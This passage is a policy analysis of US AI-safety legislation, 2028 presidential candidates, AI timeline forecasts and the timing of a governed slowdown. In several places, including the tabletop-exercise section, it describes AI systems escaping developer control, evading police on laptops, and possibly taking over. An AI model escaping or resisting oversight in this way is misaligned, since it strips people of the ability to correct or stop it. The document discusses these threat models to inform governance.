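On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

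The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Both criticisms appear in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

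After its disputes with the administration, Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved. But a law could let an emergency order take effect immediately, before a judge rules, and guarantee the company a hearing within days. Anthropic's version would probably give a president who wanted a halt less power than Trump used in June.

The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security and its attention to failed containment and automated AI research. Plan A was designed mainly to control the danger of automated research, so a combination of the two bills would be more useful than either one. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

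| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | A governed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An agency that can also limit training before an emergency |
| Who checks the developers | Licensed evaluators for the largest firms | Evaluators who certify themselves | Inspectors with a legal right of entry |
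| Limit on the pace of AI development | None | None | Required |
| Matching limits abroad | None | None | Required |

Neither bill includes the compute budget that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours. The FRONTIER Act would give the United States trained evaluators and an emergency brake, but companies could race until somebody used the brake.

### The fight over state laws

Both bills would override some state AI laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. The June draft would have done so for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would block states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but still let them protect consumers and children. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending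 a model because of catastrophic risk.

Supporters say that developers need one clear standard instead of fifty. Opponents fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with weak federal ones and then do nothing for years. Many people in both parties share that fear. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Preempting state AI laws matters to a governed plan mostly as something Congress can trade. States can't make a treaty with China, and a national cap on training would replace most of their frontier rules anyway. But AI companies badly want relief from state laws. If Congress grants that relief in 2027 in return for testing and reports, it will have less to offer in 2029, when it may want the companies to accept a cap. An expiration date would help, because the companies would have to come back to Congress for an extension.

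### The likely candidates

The 2028 presidential field is still forming. *A Way-Too-Early Look at the 2028 Democratic Presidential Primary* (Bacon, 2026) calls the Democratic contest wide open. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) profiles eight leading possible candidates, including three Republicans (JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis). The table covers the people from both parties whose positions are clearest.

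| Possible candidate | What he or she has said or done about AI |
|---|---|
| JD Vance (R) | Says heavy regulation could help China and entrench the biggest companies; called AI executives' request for oversight a "Trojan horse" |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | Has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry; proposed state AI protections and limits on data centers in 2025 |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | Signed laws on independent audits in September 2026; vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 |
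| JB Pritzker (D) | Called for immediate action from industry and Washington; ended tax breaks for data centers in Illinois |
| Pete Buttigieg (D) | Says AI "of course" threatens humanity; wants federal rules like those for nuclear power or aviation |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Wants a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Supports a pause on data centers |
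| Chris Murphy (D) | Wants research to continue under rules that prevent disaster |
| Rahm Emanuel (D) | Says a pause is fine, "but then what?" |

Most of the Democrats took these positions recently. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines humans can't control. None endorsed his call, and about half, including Newsom and Buttigieg, did not respond (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). Then, on September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. Within a day, at least 22 elected politicians had answered his post with calls for regulation (Beeton, 2026, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*). Newsom and Buttigieg had both spoken up within a week.

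Candidates can evidently move fast when a warning gets enough attention. But they proposed familiar measures such as audits, certification and a new agency, and in the statements in the table, none of them called for a cap on training or matching limits in China. Khanna's proposal is among the toughest because a company would need permission before releasing a model, but it would not cover a company that automated its own research with a model it never released.

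Vance's position is the hardest to predict. He has spoken of AI mainly in terms of American power, and said in Paris in February 2025 that it "will never replace human beings". But he is suspicious of large technology companies, so he could be open to the argument that a race would leave one or two of them in control. Plan A would let smaller developers catch up, which should appeal to him more than the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators, which he might see as another advantage for companies that can afford them.

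### From a position to a platform

A policy usually gets into a presidential campaign through a candidate's staff, who look for ideas that fit the candidate's message and can be defended in a debate. Unions, donors and advocacy groups send questionnaires to the candidates, who copy rivals' popular answers. The nominee's aides then largely control the party platform, which delegates approve at the summer convention. A platform doesn't bind a president, but its promises can become policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so.

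Primary candidates benefit from positions that are easy to explain and that set them apart from their rivals. In a field of ten, a candidate who strongly attracts a fifth of the voters can do well even if most of the others are indifferent. A moratorium on data centers suits such a contest much better than a verified deal with Beijing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day, 42 percent of registered voters called limits on data center construction very important or their most important issue, Stokel-Walker reports. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Otterbein and Thompson he worried that Vance might endorse such a moratorium before the leading Democrats did.

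A losing candidate can also shape policy. Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington, ran for president in 2019 almost entirely on climate change and dropped out that August. Elizabeth Warren then adopted his clean energy plan, and Biden took up its target of carbon-free electricity by 2035. But Congress dropped the measure that would have pushed power companies toward that target, and in 2022 it passed large subsidies instead. Congress could likewise fund the safety research in a governed AI plan but leave out the limits on development.

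Other organizations are already competing to supply the ideas. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on the midterms, is putting an initial $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI, partly to be ready if worse incidents occur (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs has published five questions for candidates and compared the coming election to that of 1932 (Lehane, *2028*, 2026). Campaigns short of technical staff may welcome help from a company, so supporters of binding limits need to offer them an alternative early.

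### A new president's first months

Presidents have the most influence early in their terms, when they know least about how to use it. Paul Light, an American political scientist, described this problem in *The President's Agenda* (1982) as two cycles. Influence falls over a term as the president's popularity fades and members of Congress start thinking about the midterms, while competence rises as the staff learn which officials to call and which promises were mistakes. A White House may therefore lose the votes to pass a complicated law before it learns to write one well.

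Light found that Congress eventually passed roughly 70 percent of the proposals presidents sent it in the first three months of a term, compared with about 40 percent of those sent in the next three. Presidents probably send their most popular ideas first, so timing explains only part of the gap. Still, proposals that are already drafted have the advantage. Republicans in Congress had been promoting Ronald Reagan's tax cut since 1977, and he signed it less than seven months after taking office. Bill Clinton's team began designing its health plan after his inauguration in January 1993. Clinton sent the bill to Congress that autumn, and it failed within a year.

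A new president fills about 4,000 posts, of which around 1,300 need Senate confirmation. During Trump's first term, the Senate took 115 days on average to confirm a nominee, twice as long as under Reagan. In 2025, Republican senators changed the rules to allow a single vote on large groups of lower-ranking nominees, which helps a president whose party controls the Senate. White House staff, including the national security adviser, need no confirmation and can start work on inauguration day.

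Project 2025 shows how outsiders can use this period. The Heritage Foundation and its partners published the conservative program, which runs to more than 900 pages, in April 2023 and collected names of people willing to carry it out. It became so unpopular that Trump disowned it during the campaign, but several of its contributors later joined his administration. A nominee could likewise disown Plan A, which includes data centers in Mongolia and a citizens' dividend, and still hire people who know how to verify a halt in training.

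Working backward from an inauguration on January 20, 2029 gives roughly these deadlines. The conventions and debates have no fixed dates yet, so their entries follow the usual calendar.

| Date | What happens | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | The new Congress organizes; sponsors reintroduce bills | Questions for hearings; text that adds limits on training to the FRONTIER Act |
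| Spring 2027 | Committees write the defense and spending bills; candidates hire staff | Short amendments on chip tracking, verification and testing |
| Summer and fall 2027 | First primary debates | A two-page plan and briefings for candidates in both parties |
| January–June 2028 | Primaries | Answers to attacks about China, jobs and the stock market |
| July–August 2028 | Conventions approve the platforms | Platform wording, delivered by late spring |
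| September–November 2028 | Transition teams prepare; the election is on November 7 | Draft orders, a complete bill, a budget and a list of people to appoint |
| November 2028 – January 2029 | The president-elect's teams enter the agencies | An offer to Beijing that the new president can make at once |
| January–April 2029 | The new president has the most influence | The bill goes to Congress; White House staff begin talks |
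| Mid-2029 | Many agency heads are finally in place | Working inspections, or the early months will have produced only promises |

The heaviest drafting therefore falls in 2027 and 2028, before anyone knows who will win the presidency. Most of that work is useful whoever wins. For example, a bill that gives inspectors access to data centers needs few changes for a Republican president, though the public argument for it would be very different.

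### What a new president could do that Trump can't

A president who had campaigned on slowing AI could claim that voters wanted AI slowed, whereas Trump would have to explain why he had called the danger a hoax. But the mandate would cover only what the candidate had campaigned on. Someone who won by attacking data centers would have a mandate to restrict them, but not necessarily to let Chinese inspectors into them.

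The new president would also have four years, perhaps eight, to carry out a deal. If Trump signed one in 2028, he would hand it to a successor within months, and Beijing would know that. Four years isn't long for an agreement that would last more than a decade under Plan A, but it would let companies, agencies and China get used to the agreement before an American election threatened it.

By 2029, more people will probably have seen firsthand how AI affects jobs, schools and security. Legislation could also be easier to pass, since the new president's party may control Congress. A cap on training would still need 60 votes in the Senate unless senators changed their rules. But the Senate can pass taxes and spending with a simple majority through *reconciliation*, a special procedure for budget bills. Congress could therefore fund inspectors, or tax the compute that companies use for training,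 without any votes from the other party. A tax would not guarantee a particular pace of development, since rich companies might simply pay it, but it might slow development more than anything else a narrow majority could pass.

### How 2029 could be worse

The next president could be more hostile to a governed plan than Trump, who enjoys making agreements with Xi. Vance's record suggests that he would resist slowing American companies unless China had already agreed to slow its own. A Democrat might not support a governed plan either. Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, when the industry was much smaller, and a president would face far more pressure than a governor.

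AI may also become a partisan issue. Of the 22 politicians who answered Coxon's warning within a day, 19 were Democrats. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, told ABC News that AI had been a "jump ball" but that Democrats now have the lead. Polls don't yet show that lead, since about as many Americans trust Republicans more on AI as trust Democrats more. If AI does become a Democratic issue, the party may win elections but lose the Republican Senate votes that a treaty would need.

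Something similar happened with climate policy. In 2008, both Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, supported a cap on carbon emissions. Obama won, his party held as many as 60 Senate seats, and the House passed a cap in June 2009 with only eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it. Obama had used much of his early influence on health care, and senators from coal and oil states feared the cost of a cap. A cap on AI training would likewise threaten a fast-growing industry, and a president elected in 2028 will also have other promises to keep.

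AI companies will probably be richer by then, and more Americans will depend on them. Claims Journal reports that technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI down. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, many retirement accounts are likely to hold them through index funds. A president who halted training would then reduce the savings of people who had voted for it.

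Finally, even a president who supports the plan would start with senior posts unfilled. If the average confirmation still takes about four months, someone nominated on January 20 would take office in mid-May, and many nominations come much later. Acting officials can sign orders in the meantime, but companies and foreign governments may doubt that they speak for the president. The delay could be shorter if Congress had already set up an inspectorate staffed by civil servants who keep their jobs when the president changes.

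## How long the chance may last, and what that means for the choice

A president who takes office in January 2029 and waits until May for an agency head could still act in time in the *AI 2040* scenario, where superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. The scenario's team now expects events to move faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. The next president might be too late if this forecast is right. But if campaigners rush to persuade President Trump and the forecast proves wrong, they might waste money and goodwill that they will need later.

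### Ways the chance could pass

Supporters of Plan A say that time is short because they fear an intelligence explosion. Perhaps within months, companies would have AI that officials could neither understand nor reliably switch off. The earliest signs would appear inside the companies, in how much research AI does without help. Anthropic has published a chart of this, and Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that an explosion is near, says the chart's highest level of automation was still at zero. Another sign would be a growing gap between the models a company uses itself and those it sells.

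In the first weeks of an intelligence explosion, a government could still cut the power to the data centers, but it could not undo the explosion once AI systems had copied themselves to computers nobody was watching. Theft could also make a shutdown much less useful. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and maybe the finished model too.

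Companies could also become too powerful to restrain before their AI is superhuman. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI companies could be the world's largest by about 2028. Scott Singer notes that companies such as Anthropic already help the US government adopt advanced AI, even while arguing with it in public (Leicht and Singer). An agency that can't operate without a company's models will hesitate to shut that company down. The clearest sign that a company had become too powerful would be if the government found a serious violation and did nothing because it needed the company's product.

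Governments can reverse ordinary corporate power, but slowly. The Justice Department sued AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, in 1974, and the company did not break up until 1984. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models show that officials can still act against an AI company in an afternoon. They would permanently lose that ability if a company had AI that could outwit them. Kokotajlo suggests that a chief executive with an obedient army of superintelligences might "puppet the United States government".

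Compute could spread until nobody could count it. Almost all of it is now in large facilities that owners could declare, but some chips are already where they should not be. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, relays a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips never approved for export to China were found in at least two Chinese data centers. Nvidia has also stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after the United States tightened its restrictions. More such discoveries would be a bad sign, and so would new methods that let developers train frontier models on far fewer chips or across many small sites.

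Part of this damage would be temporary. Chips go out of date within several years, and only a few factories can make their replacements, so governments that controlled new supply would gradually regain control of most useful compute. But they could not recall a published training method or model. Researchers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a coordinated pause becomes harder when more groups can do frontier development, because every one of them has to stop.

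A collapse in relations between Washington and Beijing would end the chance of a deal, but the United States might still adopt rules at home. Kokotajlo's example is a war over Taiwan, unrelated to AI, that led both countries to stop sharing information about AI. Short of war, the signs would include canceled meetings of the new AI dialogue or an incident channel that nobody answers. Relations can recover, but the time this takes varies. China suspended military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them about 15 months later. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put off a vote on a missile treaty, and the two countries did not sign another major nuclear arms treaty until December 1987. An AI deal might survive a delay of 15 months, but probably not one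 of eight years.

The law can also obstruct the plan. Congress could override state AI rules with no expiration date and put nothing strong in their place, or the Supreme Court could rule that training a model is protected speech. Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Leicht reports that some people say the president could use it to stop companies from coordinating a slowdown. Congress can repeal a bad statute, though finding the votes may take years. A constitutional ruling would be much harder to undo, because only the Court or a constitutional amendment could reverse it.

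Finally, the public may stop listening. The *AI 2027* scenario has a date in its title, and many readers took it as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and their median forecasts were somewhat later. A year later, the AI Futures Project announced that 2027 looked right after all. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, opponents will quote that announcement for a long time. Signs of fatigue would include falling concern in polls while AI kept improving, and politicians joking about doomsday dates. This loss is the easiest of these to reverse, since one serious incident can revive public attention, but it would be damaging during the 2028 campaign. Forecasters can reduce the risk by publishing ranges and saying in advance what they would conclude if a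 date passed without the predicted event.

### Forecasts beside the political calendar

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. Sentinel, a forecasting group, recently moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events. The experts and superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

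| Forecast | What would arrive | When | President at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Trump |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Trump |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Trump |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 50% chance by the end of 2028 | Trump, with three weeks left |
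| Thomas Larsen, August 2026 | Superintelligence | Median of 2030 | The winner of the 2028 election |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, 25% chance by 2039 (if before 2100) | Someone elected much later |

If the November forecast is right, companies will automate AI research before the first primary votes of 2028. Only Trump, the new Congress and the companies could then act in time, and Leicht judged in September that Congress probably would not. If Kokotajlo's July median is right, the critical moment could fall in the 74 days between the election on November 7, 2028 and the inauguration, when voters have chosen a successor but the outgoing president still holds power. Larsen's date would give the next president about a year. The panel's median would leave time for several presidents to try.

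The November forecast rests mainly on one investigation, in which the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used an index that combines many tests into a single score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterward, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the speedup came from AI.

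Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates. A pace of 1.9 times the old level is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. By that estimate, the real world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

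They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster employees say AI makes them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November, and a somewhat later median when they also require a match for May.

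The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on the same company. METR also found that other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests were gave a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80 percent share, AI would have raised the pace to between 1.1 and 2.5 times its old level. At the low end, AI has barely raised the pace so far. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. The forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

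The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that between the winter and April, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had barely changed. The large jump followed less than three months later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which they later revised to about 75 percent. That comparison used a wide set of measures, so it does not contradict November's. Still, anyone who planned around the latest date would have had to replan repeatedly.

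Forecasters who expect slower AI progress have a worse recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have been fairly accurate to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

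Something similar happened to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

But the panel's distant date for AGI may conflict less with the short forecasts than it seems. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their tasks, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, for no more than five times what those people cost. An AI might fail that test for years because it did legal work poorly or cost too much, even if it could run a laboratory's AI research, which matters more to a governed plan than automating law.

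*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for slower change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says this view holds "unless and until" there is a break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself.

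Narayanan doesn't think Anthropic's chart of automation shows such a break. He separates several steps that people often confuse: handing a task to AI, automating it, automating a whole process, speeding up progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. His example is software, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, but they still needed their engineers. Work got done moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users gained. He expects the same in research, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

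METR's estimate is evidence against part of this view, since its index measures how good the models are rather than how busy the researchers are. Narayanan could reply that rising test scores are not the same as scientific progress, which can be judged only in retrospect. Other writers share his doubts. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, presents a skeptic's case about self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). The economics writer Noah Smith suspects that people who worry about AI safety are too preoccupied with this one event in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026).

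### Automated research is not the point of no return

Most of the dates in the table concern what AI will be able to do, and none is a forecast of when it will be too late for a governed plan to work. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes three predictions that are often made together: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterward. Someone can accept the first and reject the others. For example, companies could automate their research in 2027 and then spend three years waiting for enough chips to run their experiments. In that case, a president who took office in 2029 would find the problem more urgent but could still act on it.

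The chance could also end before AI research is automated. A war over Taiwan in 2027 could rule out a deal with China for a decade, however capable AI was by then. The deadline also depends on which policy the government chooses. A president can order a halt as long as the machines can be found and switched off. Plan A needs more time, because governments would have to finish the inspections, publish the research and let other developers catch up before anyone had a decisive lead.

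### What the simulation exercises add

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are the main attempt to act out these last months in detail. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most of the roughly 100 games start a few months before AI research is automated. The players then take six or seven turns, covering about a year. By the end, superintelligent AIs usually exist, and they could easily take over if they are hostile, because people trying to beat their rivals have put them in charge of more and more things.

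Leaders in the games often ordered a shutdown, usually too late. Three or four games ended in nearly the same position after a shutdown. Governments had closed most of the data centers, and an international consortium was working out how to continue safely. Meanwhile, one or both of the great powers was running a secret project on a small number of smuggled chips, and an escaped AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. The AI's escape had persuaded the governments to cooperate. The organizers ran out of time before finding out who would win.

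If that pattern is realistic, relying on proof to make leaders act is risky, because the proof would be an AI that had already escaped. In another game, the AIs at several companies warned that they couldn't make the next generation safe and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster.

About ten games began with an informal agreement between the United States and China. These went better on average, but about two failed because a new administration dropped the limits. In another, researchers had made the AIs obedient, and the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

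The results of these games prove very little. The organizers choose the starting point, and a game that begins a few months before automated research leaves hardly any time for an early decision. Whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are hostile. Some of the games were part of the research for *AI 2027*, so they naturally resemble it. Players don't face voters, lawsuits or exhaustion, and they have experience from previous games that no real president has had. A hundred games with the same organizers also don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as the lack of a procedure for tracking down an escaped AI, than for estimating how much time a government will have.

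### Comparing the two presidents

Someone with a fixed amount of money or time can compare the two targets with a simple formula. Let *w* be the chance that January 2029 is not too late. Let *p1* be the chance that a given effort wins over the current president, and *p2* the chance that the same effort wins over the next one. Let *d1* and *d2* be the chances that each president's decision lasts long enough to do its job. The effort is better spent on the next president if

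*w* × *p2* × *d2* > *p1* × *d1*

Dividing both sides by *p1*, *w* and *d2* shows how much easier to persuade the next president has to be:

*p2* / *p1* > *d1* / (*w* × *d2*)

If both decisions are equally likely to last and *w* is 0.5, *p2* must be more than twice *p1*. The second set of results below uses a 50 percent chance that the current president's decision lasts and an 80 percent chance that the next president's does. The first figure is lower because a decision made near the end of a term soon passes to a successor who may not want it. All of these inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

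| Chance that January 2029 is not too late (*w*) | Required *p2*/*p1* with equal durability | Required *p2*/*p1* with *d1* = 0.5 and *d2* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.1 |

In the top right case, the next president is the better target even if somewhat harder to persuade than Trump. In the bottom right case, the next president would be the better target only if more than three times as easy to persuade as Trump. So two people who agree about both politicians can reasonably choose different targets because they disagree about AI.

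Treating a forecast of automated research as a deadline can make *w* too low. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that companies will automate their research before January 2029, and a 50 percent chance that the next president would then be too late. The explosion alone would have a 35 percent chance of closing the opportunity. If everything else has a 10 percent chance of closing it, *w* is 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59. With the unequal durabilities, *p2* then needs to be only slightly higher than *p1*. Someone more worried might use 90 percent and 80 percent, which gives a *w* of about 0.25 and means *p2* would have to be about two and a half times *p1*. A skeptic who uses 10 percent and 50 percent gets a *w* of about 0.86 and can reasonably wait.

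A campaigner should also count only how much their work raises the chance of persuasion, not the total chance. If the next president would have a 10 percent chance of adopting a plan with a new campaigner's help and a 9 percent chance without it, the campaigner contributes one percentage point. A crowded effort can therefore be a worse choice than a neglected one that is less likely to succeed.

### What the formula leaves out

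Much of the useful work, such as testing a monitoring device, drafting a bill or training an inspector, would help with either president, so it avoids the choice between them that the formula requires. Suppose such work adds one percentage point to the chance of winning over each president. With a *w* of 0.5 and the unequal durabilities, it is worth 0.01 × 0.5 for the current president plus almost 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 for the next, or about 0.009. A campaign that focused on the next president and added two points there would be worth 0.008. The shared work is therefore worth slightly more, even though it does only half as much for the next president. A wrong guess about *w* also does less harm if the work helps with both.

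An early attempt can affect a later one. Suppose a failed campaign to persuade Trump made AI limits look hopeless, or turned one party against them, and this cut the next president's chance of adopting a plan from 10 percent to 7 percent. With the same inputs, the loss would be 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.8, or 0.012. The early campaign would then need at least a 2.4 percent chance of success to be worth the risk. A failed attempt could also help a later one. After President Clinton's health plan failed in 1994, Congress did not pass a health reform on that scale until 2010, but President Obama's team had studied the failure and left much more of the drafting to Congress.

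The two presidents might also adopt plans of very different quality. Eli Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 25 percent with racing, 45 percent with domestic rules that slow development, and 72 percent with a full Plan A. The domestic rules would provide 20 of the 47 percentage points that Plan A gains over racing, or a little over 40 percent of the benefit. If Trump would accept only the rules and the next president would accept the deal, the required ratio at a *w* of 0.5 would fall from 1.25 to about 0.5. It would rise if Trump were more likely than the next president to get a deal with Xi.

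The formula also assumes that the current president would act in time. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a campaign that took 18 months to persuade Trump could come too late, as could one aimed at 2029. If the chance that he acts in time were 80 percent, the required ratio at a *w* of 0.5 would fall from 1.25 to 1.

A temporary measure can be worth more than its low durability suggests, because it may increase *w*. For example, a limit on research compute that lasted only until Trump left office might delay automated research by several months, making the next president more likely to arrive in time. In that case, partial success with one target improves the odds with the other, so the two no longer compete.

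### Could acting too soon do harm?

A better argument for waiting than simple doubt about AI is that slowing AI uses up political will, so a government that can sustain limits for only a few years should impose them when they do the most good. That may be late, when AI can do much of the safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment if only people were working on it, but that a huge number of trustworthy AIs doing the research, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years. A halt in 2027 could use up the public's patience while the work was still slow. In one of the exercises, players restricted compute so severely that researchers had few AIs to study and made little progress before a new administration dropped the limits.

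Early limits could also make a later race more dangerous. Tom Davidson, who has studied how fast an intelligence explosion might go, worries about a deal that holds back research but lets companies keep building data centers. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with far more compute, and events would move much faster than if nobody had slowed down. Early rules might also target the wrong thing. Narayanan would rather regulate fully automated AI research, in which AI improves itself without people checking each round, than set limits on compute or on superintelligence. A law written before anyone had seen such research could easily miss it.

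Kokotajlo accepts much of Davidson's point and is sympathetic to limiting the growth of compute instead, since companies that went back to racing would first have to build more data centers. Plan A deals with the problem by having governments destroy the new machines if the deal ends. Kokotajlo also argues that a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, because scientists would have learned more about AI in the meantime. That is plausible if governments do destroy the machines, but Davidson's worry stands if they hesitate, which they might when the machines are worth trillions of dollars and support much of the economy.

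The best argument against waiting is that nobody can pick the right moment. It would come after AI had become useful for safety research but shortly before it became too dangerous to control, and the two points may be only months apart. The forecasters who follow the subject most closely were surprised by what METR found this autumn. A government that planned to act at the last minute would need to predict progress better than they did, and to have already built its monitoring equipment.

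The argument for waiting is therefore a reasonable objection to a long halt in 2027 but a weak objection to the preparations. Governments can track chips, train inspectors and pass a law that lets them stop AI training, all without slowing any company down yet. They could also tie limits to what AI is doing, for example by requiring approval before a company lets AI run a full cycle of research on its successor. Narayanan wants people to keep a role in that process, so such a rule might win some support from people who think an intelligence explosion is a long way off.
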